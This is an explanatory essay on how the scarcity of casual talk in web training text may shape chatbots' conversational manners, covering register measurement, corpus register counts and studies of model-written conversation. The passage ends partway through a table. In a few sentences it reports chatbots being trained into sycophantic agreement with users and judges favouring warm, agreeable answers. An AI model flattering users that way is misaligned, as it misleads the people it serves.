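# How the register skew of web text shapes language models' social and conversational norms

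## What is register, and why might web text teach a model different manners from talk?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce language by predicting text. Most of that text is writing from the web, including articles, reference pages, forum posts and advertisements. People also talk a great deal face to face or on the phone, and very little of that talk becomes text. Linguists use the word register for a variety of language that goes with a situation, such as casual conversation, news or instructions. Register skew is the difference between the mix of registers in a model's training text and the mix in people's everyday language. This skew might matter for manners, because people do much of their refusing, apologising, complaining and consoling in conversation.

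In April 2026 the historian Ada Palmer and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in a Guardian essay, *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, that the skew already shows in how chatbots respond. Models learn from textbooks, social media and the scripted speech of film and television, they write, and have "minimal access" to unscripted conversation. Their best example is ChatGPT's answer to "I hate Beth!", which combines an affirmation ("That's completely valid"), an offer ("I'm here to listen") and a question ("What's going on?") in one block that nobody can interrupt, far longer than a plausible reply in conversation. To "What's Beth's deal?!" ChatGPT responded with a bulleted list of guesses about who Beth might be.

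The essay is an opinion piece and the Beth replies are anecdotes. Palmer and Schneier do not set them beside what people say in the same spot, or beside the output of a model with different training text. But their argument does come apart into three claims that researchers can test:

- The text that models learn from contains little unscripted talk.
- Models absorb written norms from that text and carry them into conversation.
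- The later training that turns a model into an assistant does not put this right.

Counting can show what web text contains, but it is much harder to establish whether models absorb their norms from it, because a difference between a chatbot and a person could have other causes. Palmer and Schneier suggest one themselves when they write that many chatbots have instructions to agree with users, and that training makes them sycophantic. If so, some of the odd manners come from later training. They also hold that online hostility shapes chatbots' answers even when the answers avoid it. As it stands, this claim is nearly untestable, because a rude answer and a studiously polite one would both support it.

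### How linguists measure register

Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a language variety associated with a particular situation of use, including its communicative purposes. To describe one, an analyst sets out the situation, finds the words and structures that are common in it, and explains why they suit it. In their sample conversation, friends walking to a restaurant use "I", "you" and questions often, because each speaker has a listener present and can share personal opinions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular, gets no reply and normally leaves private feelings out, so news reports have few of these features. Both registers contain pronouns and nouns, but in very different proportions.

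A register is a variety of language tied to what the speaker is doing, whereas a dialect is tied to who the speaker is (region, class, ethnicity), so one person moves between registers all day. Drawing on these distinctions, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that a language model always models whatever variety its training corpus represents, even if nobody has identified that variety or the corpus represents it badly. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, gives the hypothetical example of a corpus that is 60% Wikipedia, 20% news and 20% social media. A model of that blend and a model of late-night phone calls would both count as models of English, but there is little reason to expect the same manners from them.

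The standard way to measure how much two registers differ comes from the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 study of English, summarised in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024). Biber took texts from 15 written and 6 spoken registers, plus personal and professional letters, and used a computer to count 67 linguistic features in each text. Most of the features are small, such as the past tense, the pronoun "it", contractions, "because" and prepositions left dangling at the end of a clause (from the online list *feature categories*).

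Biber then used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of features that rise and fall together across texts. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to use "I" and "you" often and to have few nouns. Each group is a dimension. The analyst starts interpreting only at this point, by working out what purpose the grouped features could share. *Variation in Language and Cohesion across Written and Spoken Registers* (Louwerse, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) lists the six dimensions by name. The descriptions in the table's right-hand column follow the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, a teaching page on Biber's results.

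| Dimension | What a high score looks like |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Involved versus informational production | Many pronouns, contractions and verbs of thinking, few nouns, as in phone calls |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | Past tense and "he", "she", "they", as in fiction |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses that spell out who or what is meant, as in official documents |
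| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | "Will", "should", "if" and verbs of urging, as in professional letters |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Passives, as in academic prose |
| 6. On-line informational elaboration | "That" clauses that carry a speaker's attitude, as in speeches |

Dimension 1 matters most here. Each feature's loading on it is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the feature follows the group. The University of Bamberg page gives .96 for private verbs such as "think" and "know", .91 for dropping "that" (as in "I think he went"), .90 for contractions and .86 for "you". At the other end, nouns load at −.80, word length at −.58 and prepositions at −.54. Biber (1995), in *Multi-Dimensional analyses of the four languages*, explains why those features mark informational text. Nouns are the main way a text refers to things, prepositional phrases specify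 which thing is meant, and long words tend to be rarer and more specific than short ones.

A text's score adds up its involved features and subtracts its informational ones, after putting them all on a common scale:

score = (sum of *z* for involved features) − (sum of *z* for informational features)

where *z* = (rate in this text − average rate) ÷ standard deviation

In the chart of first-dimension scores that Biber and Egbert reproduce, face-to-face conversation averages about 35 and telephone conversation slightly more. Personal letters average around 20, general fiction near zero, editorials and hobby writing around −10, and press reports and academic prose around −15, with official documents at the bottom. Register accounts for 84% of the variation in scores. Studies of Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech have found similar first dimensions.

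The ranking doesn't support equating web text with informational text, though. Personal letters score higher than spoken interviews, and general fiction scores higher than broadcasts. The score depends on the situation (who is talking to whom, for what purpose, with how much time), so a corpus made up entirely of writing could still contain plenty of involved language, in personal blogs for instance. The 1988 ranking also predates the web, so it doesn't include forum threads or product reviews. On the other hand, Louwerse and colleagues analyzed the same registers, with substitute letters, using 236 measures, many of which track how sentences connect. The first split they found was between speech and writing, and it explained 53.5% of the variance, so how different the two look depends partly on what researchers measure.

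### One message in two registers

An invented example illustrates the first dimension. One friend says to another, "You know that café I told you about? It's shut." "Oh no, what happened?" "Well, I think maybe they couldn't pay the rent. I really liked it." A local website might report the same news in the same number of words, 27: "The popular café on Harbour Street has closed permanently, apparently because of a sharp increase in the rent. Its closure is a considerable loss for regular customers."

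| Feature | Spoken exchange | Web paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I" and "you" | 5 | 0 |
| Private verbs | know, think | none |
| Dropped "that" | I think [that] maybe they… | none |
| Contractions | it's, couldn't | none |
| Wh-questions | what happened? | none |
| Discourse particles | well | none |
| Emphatics | really | none |
| Prepositions left at the end of a clause | about | none |
| Nouns | 2 | 8 |
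| Adjectives before a noun | 0 | 4 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0 | 4 |
| Average word length | 3.7 letters | 5.1 letters |

Both versions hedge about the rent, but "I think maybe" makes the doubt the friend's own, while "apparently" doesn't attribute it to anyone. This fits a wider pattern described on the University of Bamberg page, which reports a weak seventh factor in Biber's data, the "academic hedge", made up of "seem", "appear" and words like "slightly", and notes that conversation uses other kinds of hedge. The regret also changes, from the friend's own ("I really liked it") to a loss for regular customers. A model that learned regret mainly from local news might well learn to express it on behalf of customers.

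### Why talk has these features

*Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains such differences by what each medium makes easy or difficult. Delay is a problem in conversation. A speaker who waits too long before answering seems to have dropped out, or to be implying something worse, and one who pauses halfway seems to have finished. So people start talking before they have finished planning, and settle for simpler constructions and imperfect sentences. One would expect people under this time pressure to use contractions and vague pronouns, and to drop "that". A letter writer can delay without these problems and revise in private.

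People who talk face to face also share a setting, so they can point, or say "it" and "that one", where a writer has to spell out which café on which street. The listener can answer at once, too. "You know that café I told you about?" lets a friend say "no, which one?" before hearing the news. Clark and Brennan describe an English construction that seems to exist largely for this purpose, in which the speaker names the thing first and then starts a new sentence about it ("the small blue cap we talked about before?", then "put that over the hole"). In a corpus of recorded British speech, the listener said something between the two parts 29% of the time, and in another 52% of cases the speaker paused long enough for a nod. Someone reading a web page can't respond to the writer partway through, so the construction has no use there.

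Typed chat falls somewhere between a conversation and a letter. In Clark and Brennan's comparison of media, people who converse by keyboard take turns in order, receive messages almost immediately and can reread the last few lines, but they cannot see or hear each other. Users of a text chatbot are in roughly the same position. They cannot murmur "mm" halfway through its reply, so some of what is strange about the Beth answer may come from typing rather than from training data. A fair test would compare the model with people typing to each other as well as with people talking. Typing probably does not explain the length of the answer, however. People use fewer words for the same goal when they type, because typing takes more effort than speaking, and that effort does not limit a model.

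### From features to norms

A feature is something one can count in a text, such as contractions. A conversational norm is a regular expectation about how to act in talk, such as softening a disagreement, and people notice when somebody breaks it. Nobody takes offence at a missing contraction, but someone who gets a flat "no" to an invitation may look hurt or complain. They are less likely to do so if the refusal comes with a reason. Researchers who want to establish that a norm exists therefore look at both how often people conform to it and what happens when they don't.

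Features can still be evidence of norms if interpreted carefully. Conversation analysts have long held that people delay unwelcome replies, such as rejections, and give welcome ones promptly. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, tested this on 195 responses from recorded phone calls. The most frequent cases of each kind did not differ systematically in timing. Unwelcome replies were clearly more common than welcome ones only after gaps of 700 milliseconds or more. A caller can therefore reasonably take a long silence as a sign of refusal, but can infer very little from a short one.

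The same caution applies to studies of language models. A count of hedges per thousand words measures how much a model hedges. We have to examine how each hedge is used to tell whether the model hedges where a person would, such as before turning down a request rather than before a plain fact. Text also mostly omits the pause before a refusal, which is part of the norm. A 700-millisecond silence is not recorded unless a transcriber marks it, so even training text with plenty of ordinary transcripts would contain the words of a refusal without the pause.

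### What training could do with the skew

Developers train a chatbot in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. At each point in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given "I hate Beth!", a base model might continue with a short story, a song lyric or a string of angry comments, since any of these could follow those words on the web.

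The model is next trained on example requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. In preference optimisation, people or other AI systems compare several answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Writers often use "instruction tuning" loosely for everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting a base model, GPT-3.5, for dialogue. Grieve and colleagues argue that the dialogue ChatGPT models is "much less diverse and much more artificial" than everyday conversation, though they present this as something every user knows and don't measure it. Their diagnosis differs somewhat from Palmer and Schneier's because it at least partly blames the text that developers use for further training.

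Suppose talk really is scarce in pretraining text. It does not follow that a model will talk badly. A next-token predictor learns what follows in each context, and one can think of its prediction as an average over the registers that the text so far might belong to:

P(next token | context) = sum over registers of P(register | context) × P(next token | context, register)

This is an idealisation, as no model contains an explicit list of registers, but it separates two effects. The first is on the model's default behaviour, when the prompt leaves the register open. The mix of registers in the training text then determines how likely each one is, so scarce talk makes talk-like replies improbable. The second effect is on capability. When the prompt looks like a phone transcript, conversation takes nearly all the weight whatever its share of the corpus, so what matters is whether the model saw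 enough talk to learn how talk goes. A small share can still be a large amount, since 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would be 100 billion tokens.

The scarcity of talk in the training data could therefore shift a model's default style without weakening its ability to write conversationally. In that case, asking for a friend's reply in the prompt would fix the Beth answer. If the scarcity damaged both, the same request would produce a poor imitation. Later training might also give a model a chatty default but leave it with a weak grasp of how conversation works. Or the scarcity might have no visible effect, because there was enough talk to learn from and later training set the default anyway.

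That last possibility matters because an assistant's manners have several other plausible sources. Annotators, the people who write example answers for instruction tuning, may follow guidelines on tone. The judges in preference optimisation may favour long, warm or agreeable answers, and the model will then shift towards giving them. Companies write behaviour policies and can train their models to follow them. A system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's first message, can change a model's manner without any training.

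Any of these could have produced "That's completely valid". The reply sounds more like a counsellor, or someone following a guideline about upset users, than a comment section, but this is a guess from tone, and a single reply cannot confirm it. Experiments can help narrow down the cause. Comparing a base model with its tuned version separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training, and running the same model with and without a system prompt isolates the effect of the instructions. Even then, the explanations may overlap, because annotators type their answers and judges usually read them on a screen. Later training may therefore also consist largely of writing, and an assistant could sound written even if web text had little to do with it.

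## How much conversation is there in the text that models learn from?

Palmer and Schneier's first claim, that training text contains little unscripted talk, is the easiest of their three to check, because it only requires sorting a large sample of text by register and counting. Linguists have done this by hand for the public web, and computer scientists have more recently done it automatically for a corpus meant for training language models. About 1% of the English text in that corpus is labeled "Spoken", which mostly means interviews and speeches. Another 11% or so comes from forums and similar pages. How much conversation the corpus contains therefore depends a lot on whether forum threads count.

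### Sorting the web by register

You can usually tell a printed text's register from where it appears. Recipes are in cookbooks, and match reports are in the sports section. Web pages often have no such clue. Earlier researchers mostly dealt with this by labelling a thousand or so pages themselves, each using their own categories. The few times anyone checked, even expert linguists tended to disagree about the labels, as Biber, Egbert and Davies note in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* (2015).

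The same three linguists, Egbert, Biber and Davies, built a much larger collection, now known as CORE (the Corpus of Online Registers of English). *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification* (2015) describes how. They started with 78 categories drawn up by other specialists, looked at 200 random pages, and arrived at 8 general registers with 68 subregisters. They then asked ordinary web users to label pages, and the users often disagreed.

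Over ten pilot studies the team changed the task. Raters no longer had to name a register straight away, and instead answered simple questions about the situation:

- Did the text begin as speech or as writing?
- If as writing, are several people interacting, as on a forum?
- If not, is the purpose to narrate, describe, give an opinion, persuade with facts, instruct, or express oneself in lyrics?

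Only after this did a rater choose a subregister, from a short list that fitted the earlier answers.

The team found the pages in late 2012 by searching Google for very common word sequences such as "is not the", which appear on pages about any topic and so don't skew the results toward particular ones. After removing very short pages, dead links and pages that were mostly pictures, the team had 48,571 pages from five English-speaking countries. They recruited 908 raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and four of them rated each page.

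At least three of the four raters agreed on the general register of 69% of the pages. Narrative, mostly news and sports reports, was the largest register at 31% of all pages. The raters split on another 29% of the pages, usually in the same few ways. Biber and colleagues treat these pages as real hybrids, such as a travel blog that also describes a cycle route.

Raters agreed that 325 of the 48,571 pages, or 0.7%, began as speech. Of these, 250 were interviews, 28 were transcripts of video or audio, 22 were formal speeches and 12 were film or television scripts. The classification scheme has no subregister for casual conversation. Even if all 28 transcripts and the 13 spoken pages that raters could not place were casual conversation, they would total 41 pages.

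Interactive discussion was more common, at 6.4%, and nearly 90% of it came from discussion forums and question-and-answer sites. Raters also identified it more reliably than any other register. Their agreement was 0.86 for interactive discussion and 0.46 for speech, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The sample covers only what a search engine can reach, so it leaves out private messages. That gap matters for studying how people write to their friends, but training text collected from the public web has the same gap.

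### Counting registers in a training corpus

A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers train classifiers on pages that people have already labelled. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell et al., 2025) uses one to label HPLT v2, an open corpus for training language models. Its pages come from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, two nonprofits that copy large parts of the public web.

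The classifier is a language model further trained on hand-labelled pages in five languages. It has nine main classes, CORE's eight plus machine translation. For each page it gives every label a certainty between 0 and 1. Burchell and colleagues counted every label above 0.4, so a page can have several labels or none. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, is 77% on the five training languages and 66% on 11 others.

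*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for the English part of the corpus. The last column shows each class's share of the nine-class total, 2,849 billion tokens.

| Register | Typical content | Tokens (billions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24.4% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19.1% |
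| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 14.8% |
| Opinion | Opinion pieces, sermons | 416 | 14.6% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 11.0% |
| Machine translation | Automatic translations | 306 | 10.7% |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 3.5% |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1.1% |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 0.7% |

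By this count, the corpus has almost ten times as much machine translation as speech.

The shares are less precise than the decimals suggest, because labels can overlap. In the same table, "description of a thing or a person" has 781 billion tokens, but informational description, the class it belongs to, has only 695 billion, so the nine classes can't divide the corpus cleanly. Burchell and colleagues avoid this problem by counting pages with several labels separately. These make up 23.6% of their English data, while pages with only the "Spoken" label make up 0.2% and pages with only the "Interactive discussion" label make up 6.5%. Their figures are probably lower partly because they seem to count pages rather than tokens, and a transcript can be very long. Myntti and colleagues also used a less thoroughly cleaned version of the corpus.

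Classification errors matter most for the rarest classes. If the classifier mistook 1% of the other text for speech, it would add about 28 billion tokens, nearly as many as the whole speech class contains. The forum figure seems more reliable, since Burchell and colleagues' 6.5% is very close to the 6.4% that human raters found in CORE, which used a different sample of pages. I would estimate that speech is around 1% of the text or less, but I'm not confident in the exact number.

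The proportions of registers in English web text don't necessarily hold for other languages. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) applied the CORE register scheme to Finnish, French and Swedish pages. Informational persuasion was among the four most common registers in all three languages but fairly rare in the English sample.

### Small share, large amount

Measuring the register skew also requires knowing how much of people's everyday language is speech. If we assume, for illustration, that a person speaks 10,000 words a day and writes 1,000, about 91% of their language is speech. The true share varies a lot with people's jobs and habits, but it would have to be far below 91% to match a corpus with 1% speech, most of it interviews.

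On the other hand, 32 billion tokens is roughly 24 billion English words, which would take one person more than 6,500 years to say at 10,000 words a day. If even a hundredth of that were casual talk, a model would be trained on about 65 years' worth. The low share is therefore a good reason to expect models to default to a written style, but it does not show that they cannot write conversationally.

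### What is in other corpora

HPLT v2 is only one corpus, but other open corpora draw on much the same material. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 open, mainly English corpora and lists how much of each comes from Common Crawl. Common Crawl accounts for all of C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, and for 78% of the documents in Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models. The Pile, an older corpus, is more varied. It combines web pages with many other collections, including film subtitles, YouTube captions and logs from a technical support chat.

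The leading laboratories disclose much less. The corpora behind GPT-4o and Llama 3 are unavailable for outside analysis, as Deas and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot repeat this kind of count on them. A laboratory could have licensed call-centre recordings or transcribed a great deal of video, which would make its register mix quite different from the one in the table above. The counts are therefore good evidence about public web text but weaker evidence about what any particular chatbot learned from.

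### Can forums and scripts stand in for talk?

If forum threads were linguistically close to conversation, the shortage would be much less serious, because 11% of a corpus is a lot. Biber and Egbert tested how close they are in *Orality on the searchable web* (2020) by comparing web registers with face-to-face conversation on several dimensions from Biber's method, not just the involved-informational one. This is a stricter test than counting pronouns and contractions, since a text can resemble conversation in those and still differ in other ways.

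Biber and Egbert studied a corpus of about 44,000 web documents. According to Timmis (2022), who reviewed *Voices past and present*, the volume containing the study, they found a continuum, with song lyrics, transcribed interviews, television transcripts and discussion forums as the most speech-like registers on the public web. None of these closely matched conversation. Their situations also differed from that of live online chat, including the kind where each person sees the other's words as they type. Biber and Egbert trace the linguistic differences to differences in situation.

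In a forum version of the café example from the previous section, someone might post, "Does anyone know why the café on Harbour Street has closed? I went past yesterday and it was all boarded up." Like the conversation between friends, the post contains "I" and a question, and its tone is fairly relaxed. But the poster has to name the street because the readers don't share a setting or a history with them. A stranger might reply three hours later, in one finished block.

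A model could learn a good deal from such threads about asking, answering, thanking and disagreeing, but much less about the small responses, such as a murmured "oh no", that keep a conversation going between people who know each other. Forum manners also have problems, including the hostility discussed in a later section.

Other speech-like sources depart from casual talk in different ways.

| Source | What it has in common with casual talk | Where it differs |
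| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews | Real speakers, often unrehearsed | One person asks and the other answers at length, and editors usually tidy the transcript |
| Film and television subtitles | Characters apologise, refuse and console face to face | A writer planned the lines for an audience, and subtitlers shorten them and often leave out who is speaking |
| Podcast and video transcripts | Often unscripted, with interruptions and laughter | Speakers also address an audience, and transcripts often lack "um", overlaps and pauses |
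| Public chat logs | Short turns and quick replies | People type, often to strangers and often about technical problems |
| Private messages | Friends and family, with a shared history | People type, and the messages are mostly not on the public web |

Subtitles seem to be the best source of manners in this list, because films contain many awkward refusals and scenes of people comforting each other. However, a scripted refusal has to make sense to viewers and advance the story, which may well make it blunter or wittier than a real one. Podcast talk is often spontaneous, but hosts and guests are speaking to an audience, and they seldom need to turn down an invitation or complain about the washing-up.

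Developers could combine these sources, and the weaknesses would partly cancel out, though nearly all of them would still lack the telling pauses.

### How cleaning changes the mix

Before training a model on web pages, developers extract the main text, delete duplicates and throw out pages that look bad. Each of these steps can favour some registers over others. Myntti and colleagues chose the less thoroughly cleaned version of HPLT v2 for this reason, even though models trained on it do slightly worse.

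Some conversation is lost at the first step, when text is extracted from web pages. Burchell and colleagues used an extraction tool that can keep or drop the reader comments under an article, and they set it to drop them. In CORE, comments followed 33% of narrative pages, 37% of opinion pages and 55% of personal blogs. Dropping comments probably also removes a fair amount of abuse, so a developer might well want to do it anyway.

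Other rules filter pages by length. Burchell and colleagues discarded pages with fewer than 500 characters and pages whose segments (roughly, lines) averaged fewer than five words. These rules are a sensible way to remove menus and lists of links, but they can also remove conversation. The friends' conversation about the café is only about 130 characters long, so it would be discarded if it were a page of its own. A long transcript would pass the first rule but could fail the second if it put every "yeah" and "mm" on a separate line. It is unclear how many real transcripts this affects.

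Deduplication is less obviously connected to register. HPLT v2 removed near-identical pages only within each crawl (one round of copying the web), so a page found in ten crawls could appear in the dataset ten times. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with about 30 trillion tokens, in which near-duplicates were removed across all crawls for most languages. The most common subregisters in v2 were narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles. In the new version, news reports usually came first, and pages describing something for sale were also very common in the larger European languages.

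Oepen and colleagues think deduplication probably explains the change in blogs and encyclopedia articles. If they are right, personal blogs, one of the chattier kinds of writing, lost their top place because of a step that has nothing to do with style. English was an exception because the team kept the older method for English, Russian and Chinese to save computing time.

The last step is to judge quality. Some developers remove any page containing a word on a blocklist. Others train a classifier to recognise pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia, or ask a language model to rate how educational a page is. To check a filter, they often train a small model on the remaining text and test its knowledge and reasoning. Forums and transcripts improve scores on these tests less than instructions and descriptions do, as a later section explains, so developers who choose data this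 way have a reason to cut forums and transcripts.

### A measured case: African American Language

Deas and colleagues measured what happens to African American Language in this process. This variety of English, which many African Americans speak, has its own grammatical rules. One of its features is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running". It is a dialect rather than a register, but the study is useful here because it also compares speech, tweets and song lyrics.

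The researchers ran a classifier over the 12 corpora. It found African American Language in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in each corpus except FineWeb-Edu, a strictly educational corpus that they used as a baseline. They put the share of Americans who speak the variety at around 10%. In FineWeb-Edu, the share of documents was 0.0009%, about one-thirtieth of the share in FineWeb, the broader corpus it was selected from.

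Even these small numbers may be too high. Three linguistically trained speakers of African American Language checked 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of the variety in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated only slightly more likely than not to contain it, but in only 23% of those it gave the highest probabilities, possibly because rappers' names and abbreviations caused false positives. The classifier presumably also misses some texts, so the true share could be higher or lower, but only a very large error would bring it near 10%.

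C4 exists both with and without its blocklist, so the effect of that one filter is easy to see. The version without the blocklist has 395 million documents, of which 447,032 count as African American Language. The blocklist removes about 8% of all documents but 37% of the African American Language ones. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most frequent feature of these documents before filtering and became much less prominent afterwards.

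The African American Language that remains in C4 after filtering is often not ordinary talk. About 12% of the documents in the variety share a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Among the texts in which annotators found features of the variety, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the style. A model trained on this text would learn the variety largely from performance or advertising, with few examples of how its speakers talk at home.

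Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters. Thirteen were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. White Mainstream English is the variety associated with White Americans and with sites such as Wikipedia. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using a formal reference source doesn't always produce the expected bias.

In a second test, the researchers gave the same filters three kinds of African American Language: transcripts of natural dialogue, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the dialogue than the lyrics or tweets, which suggests that they weren't simply rejecting anything that looked like speech. The researchers had joined consecutive turns by the same speaker, which may have made the transcripts look more like normal paragraphs, but the result still counts against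 the idea that quality filters are the main reason for the shortage of conversation.

Deas and colleagues point instead to the scarcity of such transcripts online. CORE supports this, because it was built without this kind of quality filter and still contains almost no casual conversation. A developer who wanted more casual conversation would gain little by loosening the filters and would probably have to record or license it.

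## Can a model talk like people in everyday conversation when asked to?

Although casual talk is scarce in public training text, models might have seen enough of it to produce a good conversation on request. Several research groups have tested this by asking models for conversations and comparing them with recordings of real ones. The models fall short on most measures, and more detailed instructions often make them overdo what they previously left out. They do much better in live typed chat, where a model with a good prompt can pass for a person.

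### Asking for five registers

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* They had seven instruction-tuned open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, write texts in five registers. For casual conversation, the human texts came from the Spoken BNC2014, a corpus of transcribed everyday conversations. For the other four registers, they were introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories from Reddit and BBC news reports. All the human texts predate ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have written any of them.

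Each prompt described the situation behind one real text but quoted none of it. For a conversation, the prompt gave the place, the topics, what the speakers were doing, how they knew each other, and details such as their ages, jobs and dialects. A prompt might describe two sisters in their thirties who are cooking together and swapping stories about a holiday. Earlier studies often gave a model a long piece of human text to continue, and Nieth and colleagues object that this lets the model copy the register's patterns from the text.

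The main prompt, though, tells the model to write "a conversation between 2 or more people" without mentioning a recording or a transcript. A novelist given the same instruction would probably leave out the false starts too. Some of the gap between models and people could therefore come from models writing a scene when the researchers wanted a transcript.

### Measuring the distance from people

The researchers used 600 texts per set and cut each text to about 400 words, the length at which the feature counts become stable. They then counted Biber's 67 features in each text and put the counts on a common scale.

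Comparing the averages of two sets would miss some differences. If half of a model's conversations were far too formal and the other half far too chatty, the average might look perfectly human. Nieth and colleagues therefore used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from the similarity between two texts, *a* and *b*:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² ÷ 2σ²)

Here ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers, and σ is the median distance between texts in that register. Identical texts score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. The distance between the human set and the model set is then:

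MMD² = average *k*(human, human) + average *k*(model, model) − 2 × average *k*(human, model)

The formula measures how much more texts resemble others from their own set than texts from the other set. Suppose pairs of human texts have an average similarity of 0.60, pairs of model texts 0.64, and mixed pairs 0.52. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.20. If the model wrote just like people, mixed pairs would be as similar as the others, and MMD² would be about zero.

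Even two sets of human texts differ a little by chance, so the distance between model and human texts would not be exactly zero even if the model wrote like people. To measure this chance difference, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts and calculated the distance between them. The upper end of the range was about 0.0025 in every register.

### Conversation is far from the human baseline

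Every model fell outside the human range in every register. Relative to the human baseline, the models' conversations were many times further from real conversations than their wikiHow articles were from real wikiHow articles.

Nieth and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell human texts from model texts using only the 67 features, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

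| Register | Classifier accuracy | Models closest to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual conversation | 98.8% | Qwen 3 |
| News | 95.4% | Qwen 3 |
| Academic introductions | 95.1% | Apertus 70B |
| Stories | 92.3% | Qwen 3 |
| wikiHow instructions | 92.0% | Apertus 70B |

In conversation, the two Qwen models (8 and 32 billion parameters) resembled people more closely than either of the 70-billion-parameter models did, so the ranking does not follow model size.

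Register skew could explain the contrast between conversation and wikiHow, since the web has plenty of instructions and almost no casual talk. But wikiHow articles also follow a fairly fixed pattern, which probably makes them easier to imitate regardless of how many a model has seen. Five registers are too few to separate these explanations.

All seven models wrote conversations that were less involved than the real ones. The models used more nouns, more adjectives before nouns and more nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "closure"). They also used more "pied piping", where a preposition moves to the front of its clause, as in the formal "the friend with whom I went" instead of the usual spoken form, "the friend I went with".

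Some of these habits also appear outside conversation. The models used longer words than people in all five registers and overused nominalisations in almost all of them. Part of the gap in conversation therefore seems to come from a general model style, which would appear even if the models had learned how people talk.

### Examples help only a little

Nieth and colleagues put one, two or three human texts from the same register into the prompt. This brought some models slightly closer to people, but none reached the human range. That suggests the models hadn't simply misunderstood what kind of conversation the researchers wanted, since seeing real transcripts should have fixed that. In conversation, Llama 3.1 8B did better with one example than with two or three.

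Rewording the conversation prompt didn't change much either. The researchers tried four other versions, with different phrasing, tone and order. The distances changed somewhat, especially for the smaller models, but the ranking stayed the same. Bad wording is therefore a less likely explanation, although three short examples may not be enough to overcome a strong tendency.

When Nieth and colleagues added up the variation in all 67 features, the models generally varied less than people in the four written registers but more than people in conversation. The models therefore aren't just repeating one stiff version of a chat, contrary to the usual picture of them as monotonous writers.

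Scaling might explain some of this, because the researchers measured each feature's variation relative to its variation among humans. People hardly ever use pied piping in casual talk, so a few model conversations with several cases would add a lot to the measured variation. The models may also have responded to some prompts as film scenes and others as interviews. Either way, training models only to be more varied would not make their conversations more human.

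### Phone calls between strangers

Feature counts treat a conversation as a single block of text, so they capture little of how speakers respond to each other. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) examines this directly, using Switchboard, a corpus of about 2,500 phone calls in which people, mostly strangers, discuss an assigned topic.

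GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, wrote 200 calls per set-up. The prompts gave the topic of a real call and the speakers' age, gender and education. Most also included instructions to use greetings, small talk and polite goodbyes, and some included instructions to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to make the call sound natural. In the table, "markers" means these three words. Syntactic alignment is how much each turn repeats the grammatical patterns of the previous turn, measured first early in the discussion and then later. The last column gives the share of judges who thought a 400-word excerpt came from a real call.

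| Source of the calls | Words per turn | Syntactic alignment, early → later | "Uh-huh" per 100 words | Judged human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 14 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 1.03 | 64% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 53 | 0.28 → 0.33 | about 0 | 35% |
| GPT-4, asked for markers | 56 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Claude, not asked for markers | 84 | 0.36 → 0.40 | about 0 | 48% |
| Claude, asked for markers | 78 | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.14 | 24% |
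| Vicuna, asked for markers | 17 | 0.14 → 0.15 | about 0 | 18% |
| Wayfarer, asked for markers | 19 | 0.18 → 0.17 | about 0 | 16% |

The turns in the GPT-4 and Claude calls are four to six times as long as people's. Few callers would talk for 80 words without stopping or being interrupted.

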